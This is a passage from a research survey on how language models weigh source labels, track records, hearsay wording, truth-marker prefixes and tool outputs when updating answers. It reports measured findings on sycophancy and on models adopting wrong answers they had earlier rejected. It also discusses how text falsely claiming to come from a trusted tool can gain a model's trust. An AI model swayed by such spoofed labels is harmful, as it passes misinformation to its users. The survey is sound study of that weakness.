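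When the researchers repeated the selection using only examples with credible sources, 30% to 39% of the chosen parameters were the same as before. The overlap was 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection with new examples of sycophancy, and about 1% when they selected for factual recall. Sycophancy and deference to credible sources therefore share part of their mechanism but not all of it, so it may be possible to reduce one without the other. The explanation covers only deference on factual questions, since the same change had no consistent effect on flattering feedback or on excessive validation of users' moral views.

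### Why the studies disagree

GPT-5.4 hardly used track records in Zhang and colleagues' test, while all four models in Shapira and colleagues' test followed a source more often when its stated accuracy was higher. No model took part in both experiments, so the results may differ because the models do. The tasks also differed. Shapira and colleagues gave one source's accuracy as a percentage in the same sentence as the claim, and nothing else in the prompt bore on the answer. Zhang and colleagues' models had to work out two records from earlier cases and weigh them against other evidence about the binder. Restating the facts helped, which suggests that this difference matters, at least in some models. The gap in accuracy was also smaller in Zhang and colleagues' test (88% against 50%) than in Shapira and colleagues' (90% against 20%).

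The expert label also had a much larger effect in Bajaj and Tiganj's experiment (20 to 25 points) than in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (at most 7). The main reason is probably that Bajaj and Tiganj used nine unanimous human experts, who are more persuasive than the single specialist AI assistant in the other experiment. The models in that experiment had also already committed to an answer. Whether the prompt includes the evidence seems to matter less, because Bajaj and Tiganj found similar gaps on BoolQ, which supplies a passage, and StrategyQA, which doesn't.

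The findings on tools are the hardest to reconcile. Shapira and colleagues found that tools were among the most influential sources, but *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* found that a wrong answer did no more damage when credited to a tool than when it had no source. That study called its tool "unverified", which invites doubt, while Shapira and colleagues described a tool for looking up answers, which sounds authoritative. The description seems to matter more than whether the answer comes directly from the tool. In most of the models Shapira and colleagues tested, a user who reported what the tool had returned was nearly as persuasive as the tool's own output. Their experiment had no condition without a source label, so it can show that models are swayed more by a tool than by a user, but not how much of either effect would remain without the label.

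## Does wording a claim as fact or as hearsay change its effect?

Truth markers let a writer present a claim as fact or as hearsay without naming a source. This wording usually affects how language models respond, but much less than the claim itself does.

### How grammar marks commitment

Someone who writes "The clerk knows that the bridge opened in 1931" also vouches for the date, while someone who writes "The clerk says that the bridge opened in 1931" does not, and could add that the clerk is wrong. Linguists call a verb *veridical* if a sentence containing it implies the claim that follows, so "knows" is veridical and "says" isn't. A writer who negates "knows", as in "The clerk doesn't know that the bridge opened in 1931", still takes the date for granted. Linguists call content taken for granted in this way a *presupposition*.

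Readers are less strict than this definition. Jhang cites Ross and Pavlick (2019), who tested 137 verbs in 1,500 pairs of sentences and found that both people and BERT, an early language model, tended to treat the verbs as veridical. This tendency is reasonable, because people mostly report things they believe. It also suggests that "knows" and "says" will differ less in practice than in logic.

Some languages mark the source of a claim in their grammar. Turkish has two past-tense endings, -DI and -mIş, where the capitals stand for sounds that vary. "Ahmet Ali'yi gördü" means that Ahmet saw Ali, and traditionally suggests that the speaker witnessed it. "Ahmet Ali'yi görmüş" suggests that the speaker inferred it or heard it from someone. Linguists disagree about whether -DI itself marks direct evidence or is just a past tense from which listeners infer it.

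*Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (Karakaş and Şimşek, 2026) tested whether the choice of ending also depends on trust. In the study, 75 native speakers completed sentences such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water …" and "According to the lady next door, the water …". Among answers that used either -DI or the hearsay ending -mIş, -DI made up 67.7% for trusted sources and 51.8% for less trusted ones, even though the information was always second-hand. The choice of ending therefore reflects how much speakers trust a source as well as how they got the information.

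The ending -mIş is weak evidence that a source is unreliable. Speakers used it about 1.5 times as often for the less trusted sources (48.2% against 32.3%), so seeing it should raise a reader's odds that the source is unreliable by about half.

Ten language models did a similar task on 200 sentences, with mixed results. When the prompt asked for a past-tense verb, Gemma-3-27B used -DI in 97.9% of its classifiable answers for trusted sources and 84.5% for less trusted ones. This drop is nearly as large as the one among human participants, although the model used -DI far more often overall. Under a more open prompt, Orbita shifted in the opposite direction, from 67.5% for trusted sources to 81.5% for less trusted ones. Many answers to that prompt used neither ending, and no model gave a classifiable answer for more than 64.5% of the sentences.

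These results concern the endings models write. A model could write -DI by default and still give less weight to a claim it reads with -mIş.

### The same sentence, learned or overheard

Jhang used his captioned scenes to test how models respond to such wording in English. Each prompt added a new sentence that made the original statement about the scene more or less likely. One version introduced the new sentence with "Here is something else you learned", and the other with "Someone said that". The model then estimated the probability of the original statement rather than the labelled one, so it couldn't produce the effect just by repeating the labelled sentence.

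Under the "learned" wording, the new sentences moved the estimates by an average of 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points in the expected direction, depending on the configuration. Hearsay moved them 2.0 to 8.9 points less in 13 of the 15 configurations. The exceptions were gpt-oss-120b, with a difference of 0.9 points, and Qwen3.5-4B, in which hearsay had a slightly larger effect. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

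In the 13 configurations that responded, the new sentence had 11% to 37% less effect when it was worded as an anonymous remark than when it was presented as known. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had a difference clearly above 5 points, the smallest difference Jhang had decided in advance would matter.

Both introductions are labels, because "something else you learned" presents the sentence as true. The experiment had no blind condition, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from each label. It also tested only one phrase of each kind.

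The table gives results for seven of the configurations. The first four columns of results show the average change in probability, in percentage points. The last two show how often an answer moved in the wrong direction.

| Model | Supporting sentence, learned | Supporting sentence, hearsay | Opposing sentence, learned | Opposing sentence, hearsay | Wrong direction, learned | Wrong direction, hearsay |
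|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +15.9 | +15.0 | −21.3 | −18.3 | 14.6% | 17.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | +14.4 | +4.7 | −25.6 | −25.7 | 16.3% | 22.1% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | +25.9 | +23.3 | −24.7 | −16.5 | 9.2% | 11.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | +17.8 | +16.1 | −17.3 | −17.2 | 16.3% | 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +25.4 | +24.0 | −18.6 | −13.9 | 7.9% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | +26.9 | +25.5 | −26.4 | −19.6 | 6.2% | 9.2% |
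| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | +27.9 | +24.9 | −28.7 | −23.5 | 5.0% | 7.9% |

Supporting and opposing sentences lost different shares of their effect when worded as hearsay instead of known fact, which suggests that models don't simply give hearsay a fixed fraction of the weight of a known fact. In OLMo-2-7B, supporting sentences lost two-thirds of their effect and opposing sentences lost none. In gpt-6.1-sol, supporting sentences lost 10% and opposing sentences lost 33%. Jhang noticed this pattern after seeing the results and did not test it, so the details may not hold up.

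Hearsay also seemed to make some models more uncertain, as one might expect of a rumour. When Jhang asked for five estimates instead of one, the five larger configurations in the table gave estimates that were 6% to 11% more spread out after hearsay than after the same sentence presented as something learned. The spread fell by 13% in Qwen3-8B and did not change in OLMo-2-7B.

More reasoning did not reliably change the effect of the wording. Gemini 3.8 Flash showed the same average difference at low and high reasoning effort. In a small exploratory test, asking gpt-4.1-mini for a few sentences of reasoning before answering made it distinguish supporting from opposing hearsay almost as well as it did with learned sentences. The same request did not help gpt-4o-mini.

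### Why hearsay can move an answer the wrong way

In all seven configurations in the table, hearsay produced more movement in the wrong direction than the same sentence presented as learned. Simple discounting doesn't predict this. Suppose p₀ is the model's prior, p_L its answer after a learned sentence and d a discount between 0 and 1. The answer after hearsay would be:

p_H = p₀ + d × (p_L − p₀)

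If a learned sentence raises a probability from 60% to 80% and d is 0.75, the same claim worded as hearsay should raise it to 75%. If d is 0, the probability would stay at 60%, and no value of d between 0 and 1 could take it lower.

Jhang collected the prior and the later answer in separate conversations, so some of the change between them is random. Suppose a sentence raises answers by 10 points on average, and random variation in the change has a standard deviation of 10 points. About 16% of answers would then fall. If the model discounted hearsay, so that the average rise was only 8 points, about 21% would fall. OLMo-2-7B's answers vary by roughly this much, so discounting and random variation together could explain most of its increase from 16.3% to 22.1%.

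Noise explains the rise in wrong-way answers less well for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Its movement scores differed by only 1.4 points on average when Jhang repeated the questions, yet its wrong-way answers rose from about 19 to 30 out of 240. These counts are small, and the seven configurations shared many test sentences, so their agreement is weaker evidence than seven separate experiments would be.

Jhang offers two explanations for the reversal, if it is real. People sometimes say "someone said that" to hint that they doubt a claim, and models may have learned to treat the phrase as a sign that the claim is false. A model might also start reasoning about the conversation instead of the scene, including why anyone would make such a remark. The experiment doesn't directly support either explanation.

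One item, which describes two college football players in a game, shows how large a reversal can be. The opposing sentence claims that the players are all ten years old. The table shows the probability two models gave to the item's original statement.

| Model | Before the new sentence | "Something else you learned" | "Someone said that" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 95% | 0% | 99% |

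Gemma's answer fell from 80% to 0% after the learned sentence but rose from 80% to 100% after hearsay. Since the new sentence should lower the probability, these changes count as 80 and −20 points of movement in the expected direction. If Gemma had simply discounted the hearsay, its answer would have been between 0% and 80%.

An answer above 80% could still be coherent, but only under odd assumptions. Let U be the claim that the players are ten, R the remark that they are, and H the original statement. If the remark matters only as evidence about the players' age, then:

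P(H | R) = P(H | U) × P(U | R) + P(H | not U) × P(not U | R)

Gemma's answer after the learned sentence implies that P(H | U), the probability of H if the players are ten years old, is 0. For its answer to reach 100% after the remark, H must be certain if the players aren't ten, and the remark must have ruled out that they are. The original 80% then implies that Gemma initially assigned a 20% probability to these college players being ten, and that someone's suggestion that they were ten lowered it to 0.

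It seems more likely that the rumour was so implausible that Gemma disregarded it and then answered about the original scene with more confidence. Gemini's answer fits this explanation well, since it barely changed, from 95% to 99%. It is sensible for a model to disregard an absurd rumour but accept the same sentence when the prompt presents it as something already learned.

Other items show the same near-total dismissal. One opposing sentence claimed that a child with a backpack was running away from home. Five models gave the original statement a probability of 0% to 5% when they had "learned" this, but 60% to 85% when someone had said it. A modest average difference could therefore come from a model dismissing a few sentences and accepting many others almost in full. For Gemma 4 26B, 18 dismissals as large as the football one among the 240 new sentences would be enough to produce the whole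 average difference of 7.6 points.

### Commands, hedges and sarcasm

Jhang cites Zhou and colleagues (2023), who found that adding phrases such as "I'm sure" or "I've heard it's" to a question changed how accurately models answered it.

Du and colleagues compared a much wider range of wordings. They expressed 3,462 false claims in each of their 19 ways, making 65,778 prompts, and analysed 16 models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. For each wording, they calculated how often a model followed the prompt (C) rather than its own earlier, correct answer (M), leaving out inconsistent replies:

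context-following rate = C / (C + M)

If a model endorses the false claim 60 times, endorses the fact 30 times and contradicts itself 10 times, its rate is 60/90, or 67%, leaving out the contradictions. The researchers ranked the 19 wordings within each model, then tested whether each wording's average rank differed from what random shuffling would produce.

| Result | Wordings | Example |
|---|---|---|
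| Ranked higher | Child-directed speech, commands, formal language, appeals to authority, suppositions, emotional appeals | "Remember that London is the capital of France." |
| Ranked lower | Counterfactuals, reports of someone's belief, weak certainty, questions | "The capital of France might be London." |
| No clear difference | Plain assertion, hearsay, strong certainty, presupposition, material conditionals, informal language, social media style, poetic language, sarcasm | "I've heard that London is the capital of France." |

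Compared with the average of all 19 wordings, "might" made a claim less persuasive, but "definitely" had no clear effect. This makes sense, since a plain assertion already presents the claim as true. The test doesn't compare either word with a plain assertion, so it doesn't measure the effect of adding "might" or "definitely" to one.

Commands probably worked for more than one reason. "Remember that London is the capital of France" presupposes the claim, as "knows" does, but it is also an instruction. A model that answers "London" may be complying with the instruction rather than accepting the claim. Some of the emotional appeals raise the same problem. One, for example, orders the model to "just accept" the claim.

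Sarcasm should have ranked among the least persuasive wordings, but it ranked higher. A reader who understands "Oh sure, everyone knows London is the capital of France" takes it as a denial. Models handled counterfactuals better. "If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France" suggests that London is not the capital, and this wording was among the least persuasive.

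Hearsay had no clear effect in Du and colleagues' study, although it weakened new information in most of Jhang's configurations. Jhang compared hearsay with a phrase that vouches for the sentence, while Du and colleagues compared it with a mixture that included hedges and counterfactuals. Du and colleagues also used claims that contradicted facts the models knew and counted only complete changes of answer, so they could have missed a small effect.

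Reports of belief ranked lower. "My brother believes the capital of France is London" attributes the claim to a particular person and can suggest that the speaker disagrees. A speaker who says "I've heard that" also doesn't vouch for the claim, but gives less reason to think they reject it.

Larger Llama and Gemma models followed false claims less often than smaller ones. Instruction-trained models also tended to follow false claims less than their base versions, but the instruction-trained version of Qwen3-8B followed them 18.1 points more. In some model families, the kind of wording made more difference in larger models. The largest models in the study are small by current standards, so it's unclear whether wording affects today's strongest systems on questions they can already answer correctly.

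A model can interpret a hedge correctly without using it to form its own answer. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, asked ten models how likely a speaker thought a statement was, given phrases such as "probably" and "highly unlikely". Seven turned the phrases into probabilities much as people do. However, their estimates of the speaker's view also depended on their own knowledge of whether the statement was true, more than people's estimates did.

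### What models expect after "factually true"

In these experiments, the model read a claim and then judged it. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reversed the order by giving the model a truth marker and measuring how much probability it assigned to a claim coming next. For example, a model may assign a higher probability to "Paris is the capital of France" after "The following statement is factually true:" than after "The following statement is factually false:". If this difference is larger for true claims than for false ones, it reveals something about the factual information the model has learned.

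For a claim y, let q₁(y) be its probability after the true prefix, q₀(y) its probability after the false prefix, and L its length in tokens. The evidence that the claim is true is:

E(y) = [log q₁(y) − log q₀(y)] / L

The researchers average this figure over five pairs of prefixes with similar meanings. They then convert it to a probability with the logistic function σ, which turns log-odds into probabilities:

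P(true | y) = σ(E(y) + α)

Here α is the prior log-odds that a claim is true, which is 0 if half the claims are true. This is Bayes' rule, except that dividing by length makes the result approximate.

Suppose a true claim of six tokens has a log-probability of −6.0 after the true prefix and −7.2 after the false one. Dividing the difference of 1.2 by six tokens gives an E of 0.2, so the estimated probability of truth is 55%. If a false claim of the same length has a log-probability of −14.0 after the true prefix and −13.4 after the false one, E is −0.1 and the estimate is 47.5%. The method ranks the two claims correctly, even though both estimates are close to 50%.

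The subtraction removes influences that have nothing to do with truth. An unusual name makes a claim less likely after either prefix, so most of its effect cancels out. Srey and colleagues show that this can improve calibration. If the errors in the two log-probabilities have the same average, a standard deviation of s and a correlation of ρ, and α is correct, then:

calibration error ≤ s/(2√2) × √(1 − ρ)

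The upper limit falls as the two errors become more correlated. With s = 1, it is about 0.35 when the errors are uncorrelated and 0.11 when their correlation is 0.9.

The researchers tested 12 pairs of models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each pair had a base version and one trained to follow instructions. The test contained 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages, on subjects such as cities, animals and chemical elements. The researchers compared the contrast with asking the model directly whether a statement was true or false. In the table, the ranking score is the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. A lower calibration error means the scores are closer to the actual frequency of true statements.

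| Method | Ranking score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Ask directly, probability of "True" | 0.591 | 0.339 |
| Ask directly, "True" relative to "False" | 0.694 | 0.206 |
| Probability of the claim, no prefix | 0.644 | 0.299 |
| Probability after the true prefix | 0.631 | 0.290 |
| Probability after the false prefix | 0.603 | 0.293 |
| Contrast between the prefixes | 0.689 | 0.115 |

The contrast was much better calibrated than either way of asking, but it ranked claims no better than comparing "True" with "False". Its calibration is less impressive than it looks, because a method that gave every claim 50% would be perfectly calibrated on a balanced test but uninformative. The contrast had a Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities) of 0.241, only slightly better than the 0.25 that method would get.

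Neither prefix was useful alone. The probability of a claim after "factually true" separated true claims from false ones slightly less well than its probability with no prefix. Even after "factually false", true claims tended to get higher probabilities than false ones, so that prefix doesn't make models predict mainly falsehoods. A claim's familiarity and wording seem to affect its probability more than the prefix does, and the prefix's small effect shows up only when the two prefixes are compared.

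How much a prefix changes a claim's likelihood still depends on the claim's content. If the prefixes changed every claim's likelihood by the same amount, the contrast could not have ranked true claims above false ones. The models must therefore connect "factually true" with what they learned in training, at least loosely. The experiment does not show that the prefix would make a model accept a false claim, because no model had to judge a claim after reading it with the prefix.

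The results also depend on the version of the model. In base models with plain prompts, asking directly ranked claims better than the contrast did (0.782 against 0.736). In instruction-trained models with their usual chat format, the contrast ranked them better (0.652 against 0.550). Both methods scored lower in instruction-trained models, the kind people normally use, but the contrast's score fell less.

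It also requires a good estimate of the proportion of claims that are true. When true and false claims were very unevenly mixed, assuming an even split raised the calibration error from about 0.1 to 0.4. Using the correct proportion reduced the error to as little as 0.04 and did not change the ranking of claims.

The contrast between these markers was most useful in English, where its ranking score was 0.778, compared with 0.601 in Thai and 0.581 in Hindi. Srey and colleagues then trained Qwen-3.5-4B to give Hindi claims the same contrast as their English translations, without telling it which claims were true. Its average ranking score on new Hindi claims rose from 0.570 to 0.705. The model apparently had relevant knowledge that had not shown up in the Hindi contrast.

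## How much weight should a label carry, and how much does it get?

We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how large a label's effect should be if we know how often the source is right and what mistakes it makes.

### What a rational reader would do

Suppose a question has K possible answers and a source, which is right with probability r, reports answer v. To compare v with another answer y, a reader asks how likely this report would be if each were true. If v is true, the source names it with probability r. If y is true, the source must have made a mistake and must have landed on v rather than another wrong answer. When errors fall evenly on the K − 1 wrong answers, the chance of this is (1 − r)/(K − 1). Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of v against y by the ratio of these two probabilities:

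new odds = prior odds × r(K − 1)/(1 − r)

With ten possible answers and r = 0.9, a source's report multiplies the odds by 0.9 × 9/0.1, or 81, so prior odds of 1 to 10 become 8.1 to 1. On a yes-or-no question, the same source would multiply the odds by only 9, because there is only one wrong answer it could give. With ten answers, a source that is right 10% of the time is no better than a guess, so its report leaves the odds unchanged.

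A source label should matter only through what it implies about the source's reliability and errors. If "engineer" implies an r of 0.9 and "stranger" an r of 0.6, the engineer's report should multiply the odds by 9 and the stranger's by 1.5, so the first label should produce odds six times as high as the second, whatever the prior. Zhang and colleagues swapped two track records, one with seven of eight reports correct and the other with four of eight. If nothing else bears on a two-way question, these records favour the better source by 7 to 1, or by about 4 to 1 after allowing for how short they are.

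A source's errors are rarely spread evenly, so a report that matches a common mistake deserves less trust than one that matches a rare mistake, even from the same source. For example, if a clerk is right 90% of the time and half of the clerk's mistakes about a bridge that opened in 1913 give the year as 1931, a report of 1931 multiplies the odds of 1931 against 1913 by 0.9/(0.1 × 0.5), or 18. If the errors were spread evenly, the figure would be 81.

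We can also use Bayes' rule to work out how reliable sources would have to be to justify a model's response to them. In Bajaj and Tiganj's experiment, Llama moved much further towards a wrong answer when it was attributed to nine experts than to nine other models. Assuming the nine reports were independent, the two shifts would be justified if each expert were right 71% of the time and each model 60% of the time. Those accuracies are modest, so the gap between the two labels looks excessive only if the nine sources might have copied one another.

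### A law with a prior weight

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, propose that models follow a similar rule with one change:

p(v)/p(y) = [q(v)/q(y)]^w × e^φ

Here v is the reported answer and y is any other answer. The model gives an answer probability q before the report and p after it. The *prior weight*, w, is how much the model's earlier preference still counts, and φ is the push that the report gives to v. In log-odds, the law is a straight line:

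new log-odds = w × prior log-odds + φ

A rational reader has a w of 1, and in the example above its e^φ is 81. The table shows what happens when w falls to 0.4 and the push stays the same.

| Prior odds of the reported answer | New odds, w = 1 | New odds, w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.08 to 1 | 5.1 to 1 |
| 1 to 10 | 8.1 to 1 | 32 to 1 |
| 1 to 1 | 81 to 1 | 81 to 1 |
| 10 to 1 | 810 to 1 | 203 to 1 |

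A weight below one pulls the prior odds towards even. This makes a report that contradicts the model more persuasive, and it leaves the model's confidence too low after a report that agrees with it. In the first row, a rational reader would still reject the reported answer, but a reader with a weight of 0.4 would accept it.

This standard is useful because it applies however reliable the source is. A more reliable source should produce a larger push, but under Bayes' rule the prior's weight is always one. Kawada and Kellis's prompts don't specify how often the calculator or the user is right, so we can't calculate exactly how large the push should have been, but we still know the rational prior weight.

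### How the weight was measured

Kawada and Kellis ran more than ten million trials on 12 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families. The tasks came from eight domains, including word problems, physics and genetics. Their main test gave nine of the models arithmetic problems that each model solved between 10% and 90% of the time.

One problem asks for 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. The researchers first record the probabilities the model assigns to 127 and to several wrong answers, such as 128, 137 and 138, with no report in the prompt. They then add a report of one wrong answer and measure that answer's log-odds against 127 again. Each wrong answer gives one point, its log-odds before and after the report, and w is the slope of the line through these points. Because the points all come from one problem, differences in difficulty between problems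 can't produce the slope.

The weight was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models. Across 51 combinations of model and domain outside arithmetic, it was between 0.13 and 0.69.

The push was often very large, ranging from 7 to 36 in log-odds across models on the problems where the researchers scored every alternative. With about 1,000 possible answers and evenly spread errors, a push of 7 would be justified if the source were right about half the time, while a push of 36 would be justified only if it erred less than once in a billion reports. Token probabilities can become this extreme when a model copies a number, so the larger figures may have little to do with trust in the source.

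### Tools, users and the model's own mistakes

The report came either from a user, in a sentence such as "For reference, my calculator showed 137", or from a calculator tool that the model had called. The table gives the prior weight for each source. The last column shows how often the model adopted a reported wrong answer that was also its own most common mistake.

| Model | Prior weight, user's sentence | Prior weight, tool's output | Own common mistake adopted |
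|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.11 | 94.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.65 | 0.35 | 99.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.85 | 0.44 | 99.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.60 | 0.00 | 93.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.61 | 0.42 | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.30 | 0.11 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.33 | 0.11 | 99.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.45 | 0.22 | 95.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.44 | 0.33 | 97.1% |

Every model's prior preference between the reported number and the correct one had less influence when the reported number came from a tool, and in Gemma-4-E4B it had none. The tool's output also moved answers more strongly toward the reported number. That stronger effect makes sense because calculators are usually more reliable than people, but a rational reader would not also give less weight to their prior preference.

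The user's wording mattered too. Models adopted wrong answers less often after "I believe the answer is 137" than after "my calculator showed 137", by a median of 17.6 percentage points. When the user mentioned the calculator but said they might have mistyped the problem, the adoption rate was between the two in eight of the nine models. The tool's name made little difference. These results agree with Shapira and colleagues' finding that a user who reports a tool's output is nearly as persuasive as the tool. The preference for tools doesn't extend to every task. Llama-3.3-70B gave the tool less weight than the user when the task was to write the complementary strand of a DNA sequence.

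Kawada and Kellis found each model's most common mistake by sampling 48 answers to every problem. They compared that mistake with wrong numbers that were similarly far from the truth but had never appeared in the samples. Gemma-4-31B adopted its own mistake 65.4% of the time and the other numbers 6.4% of the time. If this model relied on a tool that was wrong in 10% of its reports, about 6.5% of its final answers would be errors taken from the tool when those errors resembled the model's own, and about 0.6% when they resembled the comparison numbers.

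The law explains this difference. Depending on the model, the common mistake was already more probable than the correct answer on 77% to 96% of the problems tested, so the report supported the likelier answer. A rational reader would also accept such a report more easily, but one who knew that the source tended to make the same mistakes would give it less weight, like the factor of 18 for the clerk. A second copy of the same model is therefore a poor check on the first.

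### When a report is worth having

The same source can help one model and harm another. Kawada and Kellis express this as the minimum reliability at which consulting a source improves accuracy:

minimum r = (G − P₋)/(P₊ − P₋)

A source is worth consulting only if the model is more accurate overall with its reports than without them. On some problems that models could usually solve, a wrong answer close to the truth cut accuracy from 76.3% to 22.4%. If a correct report had raised accuracy to 95%, the source would have needed to be right at least 74% of the time to be worth consulting.

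On problems that models almost never solved alone, giving them a wrong answer close to the correct one raised accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%. The minimum reliability a source needs on these problems is below zero, so even a source that was always slightly wrong would have helped, presumably because a wrong answer such as 128 is a good hint that the correct one is near 127. So no fixed rule about which sources to trust can be best for every problem.

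A rational reader who knows a source's reliability can't lose accuracy on average by consulting it, because the reader can always give the report little weight. But the models lost accuracy, and for five of the nine, the estimates include a range of problems on which even correct reports lowered accuracy.

### Rejecting an answer and then using it

A model that can check a reported answer needs the label less. Kawada and Kellis used logic puzzles to test whether models make such checks. In each puzzle, the model must set each variable to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Finding a solution is hard, but checking a proposed one only requires going through the list.

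In one conversation, the model judged a proposed solution that broke at least one condition. In another, it had to solve the puzzle after a tool or user proposed the same solution. The table shows how often five of the 12 models rejected bad solutions, and how often they adopted the ones they had rejected after showing their working.

| Model | Rejected, one-word verdict | Rejected, working allowed | Adopted after rejection with working |
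|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 72.8% | 95.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.5% | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 72.8% | 100.0% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Ministral-14B | 0.3% | 99.5% | 93.0% |

Qwen3-32B rejected every bad solution when it could work through the conditions, then adopted every one of them when solving the puzzle.

Whether this shows a model acting against its own judgment depends on the test conditions. When solving, the models had to answer without any working, and the researchers had switched off their reasoning mode. When checking, they could write thousands of words of working. Without that space, most models could barely tell good solutions from bad ones, and some gave the same verdict almost every time. The solving prompt also required a value for every variable, so a model could not decline to answer even if it judged the proposal unreliable.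 Ministral-3B solved only 2.6% of the puzzles alone, so rejecting a wrong proposal would usually have meant replacing it with another wrong answer. The models also could not see their earlier rejection, which took place in a separate conversation.

The result shows that the ability to check an answer helps little unless the model uses it while answering, but it doesn't show that models give answers they think are wrong.

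Letting models show their working while they solved the task did not fix the problem in most of them. In tests on physics and DNA sequences, ten of the 12 models used at most 33 of the 4,096 available tokens in a typical reply. Among the 18 combinations of model and task where the checks were informative, models adopted between 42% and 99% of the wrong answers they had rejected. Rejecting an answer measurably lowered adoption only on the DNA task with the easiest check, which is to compare two strands letter by letter.

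Gemma-4-31B was the exception. It adopted 93% of wrong answers when it had to reply immediately. When it could work through the problem first, it adopted 45% in the third of trials with the shortest working and 21% in the third with the longest. Those trials may also have differed in difficulty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning. Still, it suggests that the newest systems, which usually reason before they answer, may do better than this experiment's main results imply. Models also made some use of their own checks. In arithmetic, they generally moved less towards a reported number when they judged it wrong in isolation, even after the researchers accounted for the number's prior probability.

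### A label that anyone can write

Models gave more weight to "my calculator showed 137" than to "I believe the answer is 137", but anyone can type either sentence. Kawada and Kellis distinguish *claimed* origin, the source stated in the text, from *authenticated* origin, a source established by something outside the text.

They prove that a reader who sees only the text can't reliably tell the two apart. Suppose a real calculator and an impostor could both produce the same text. Any rule based on the text alone must treat the two cases identically, so the impostor receives all the trust that the rule gives the calculator. If both origins are equally likely beforehand, the lowest possible error rate in guessing the origin is:

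lowest error rate = ½ × (1 − TV)

TV, or *total variation distance*, measures how much the texts from the two origins differ. It is 1 if they never coincide and 0 if an impostor can imitate the calculator's messages perfectly. At 0, the best rule is wrong half the time. A more capable model would do no better, because the text carries no information about its origin.

A secret key can supply that information. The calculator's software uses the key to compute a short code for each message, and a program outside the conversation checks the code. If the key has κ bits, an impostor without it passes with a probability of at most 2^−κ, so the error rate falls to at most 2^−(κ+1). Even a ten-bit key puts the error rate below one in 2,000. The program must report the result through a channel that the impostor can't write to, because otherwise the impostor could type "verified" too.

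Authentication establishes where a message came from, not whether it is right. A real calculator can return the wrong answer if someone mistypes the problem, and a real search tool can return a page full of false claims.

An unverified label can still deserve some weight. Suppose that calculators are right 99% of the time, that 80% of messages claiming to come from a calculator really do, and that the rest are right half the time. These messages are then right 89.2% of the time on average. With ten possible answers and evenly spread errors, such a message should multiply the odds that its answer is correct by about 74, while an authenticated one should multiply them by 891. The right weight for a claimed origin depends on how often people lie about it, which may change once they learn that a particular phrase works.

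### Testing the law's assumptions

The answer named in a report received 31% to 60% of the report's total push. The rest went to other answers, often including the correct one, whereas under the law a report pushes only the answer it names. Kawada and Kellis therefore regard the law as accurate for predicting whether a model adopts the reported answer, but only approximate for the rest of the distribution.

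They also tested the law on two reports in a row. If the prior weight is below one, the second of two agreeing reports should add less than the first, because the weight discounts the first report's effect. If an answer starts at even odds and each report has a push of 81, a rational reader who considers the reports independent reaches 6,561 to 1, while a reader with a weight of 0.4 reaches only 470 to 1. When two reports conflict, the later one should count for more. Both patterns appeared, although in seven of the nine models the second report lost less of its effect than the law predicted.

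The law treats each message as new, so it did not fit the results when a tool message was repeated exactly. Models mostly ignored the repeat, as a rational reader would. In Schuster and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, repeating a table was enough to reverse a preference.

A weight below one may not always be an error. If a reader expects a source to make the same mistakes as itself, the source's endorsement should move it less toward wrong answers it finds plausible. The test would register this as a low prior weight, even in a perfectly rational reader. However, people's mistakes seem more likely than a calculator's to resemble a language model's, so the weight should then be lower for users than for tools, but in the models it was higher for users.

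The other reason is that priors are hard to measure, and noise in a measured prior flattens the slope. Kawada and Kellis compared their measure with how often each answer appeared in the samples. They estimate that it matches the model's underlying support for an answer at only 0.38 to 0.58, where 1 is a perfect match. Measurement noise could therefore explain some of the shortfall from a weight of one. It can't explain why the same measured prior counted for less with a tool than with a user, so that comparison is the stronger evidence that labels change how models use what they already know.

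The law did pass one demanding test. The researchers fitted it to data that excluded wrong answers off by one, then used it to predict the minimum reliability for a source that makes such errors. In six of the nine models, the prediction was within 6 percentage points of the direct estimate.

### Do models' updates obey Bayes' rule?

The prior weight measures only whether a model gives its earlier view the right influence. A model's updates should also match its own judgment of how strong the evidence is. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, using models that had not been trained to follow instructions, the largest with about 15 billion parameters.

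One of their examples concerns a person's favourite novelist. They measured how much more probable a model found the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" from someone who likes Jane Austen than from someone who likes Shakespeare. They then measured how far reading that sentence moved the model towards Austen. For evidence x and two possibilities c₁ and c₂, Bayes' rule requires these two quantities to be equal:

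change in log-odds of c₁ against c₂ = log[P(x | c₁)/P(x | c₂)]

Across 6,460 cases, the correlation between the two sides ranged from 0.48 in a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 in the largest Qwen2.5 model. Larger models were generally more consistent. But every model moved too little, with slopes between 0.30 and 0.48, where 1 would be correct. At a slope of 0.4, evidence that should multiply the odds by 81 multiplies them by about 6.

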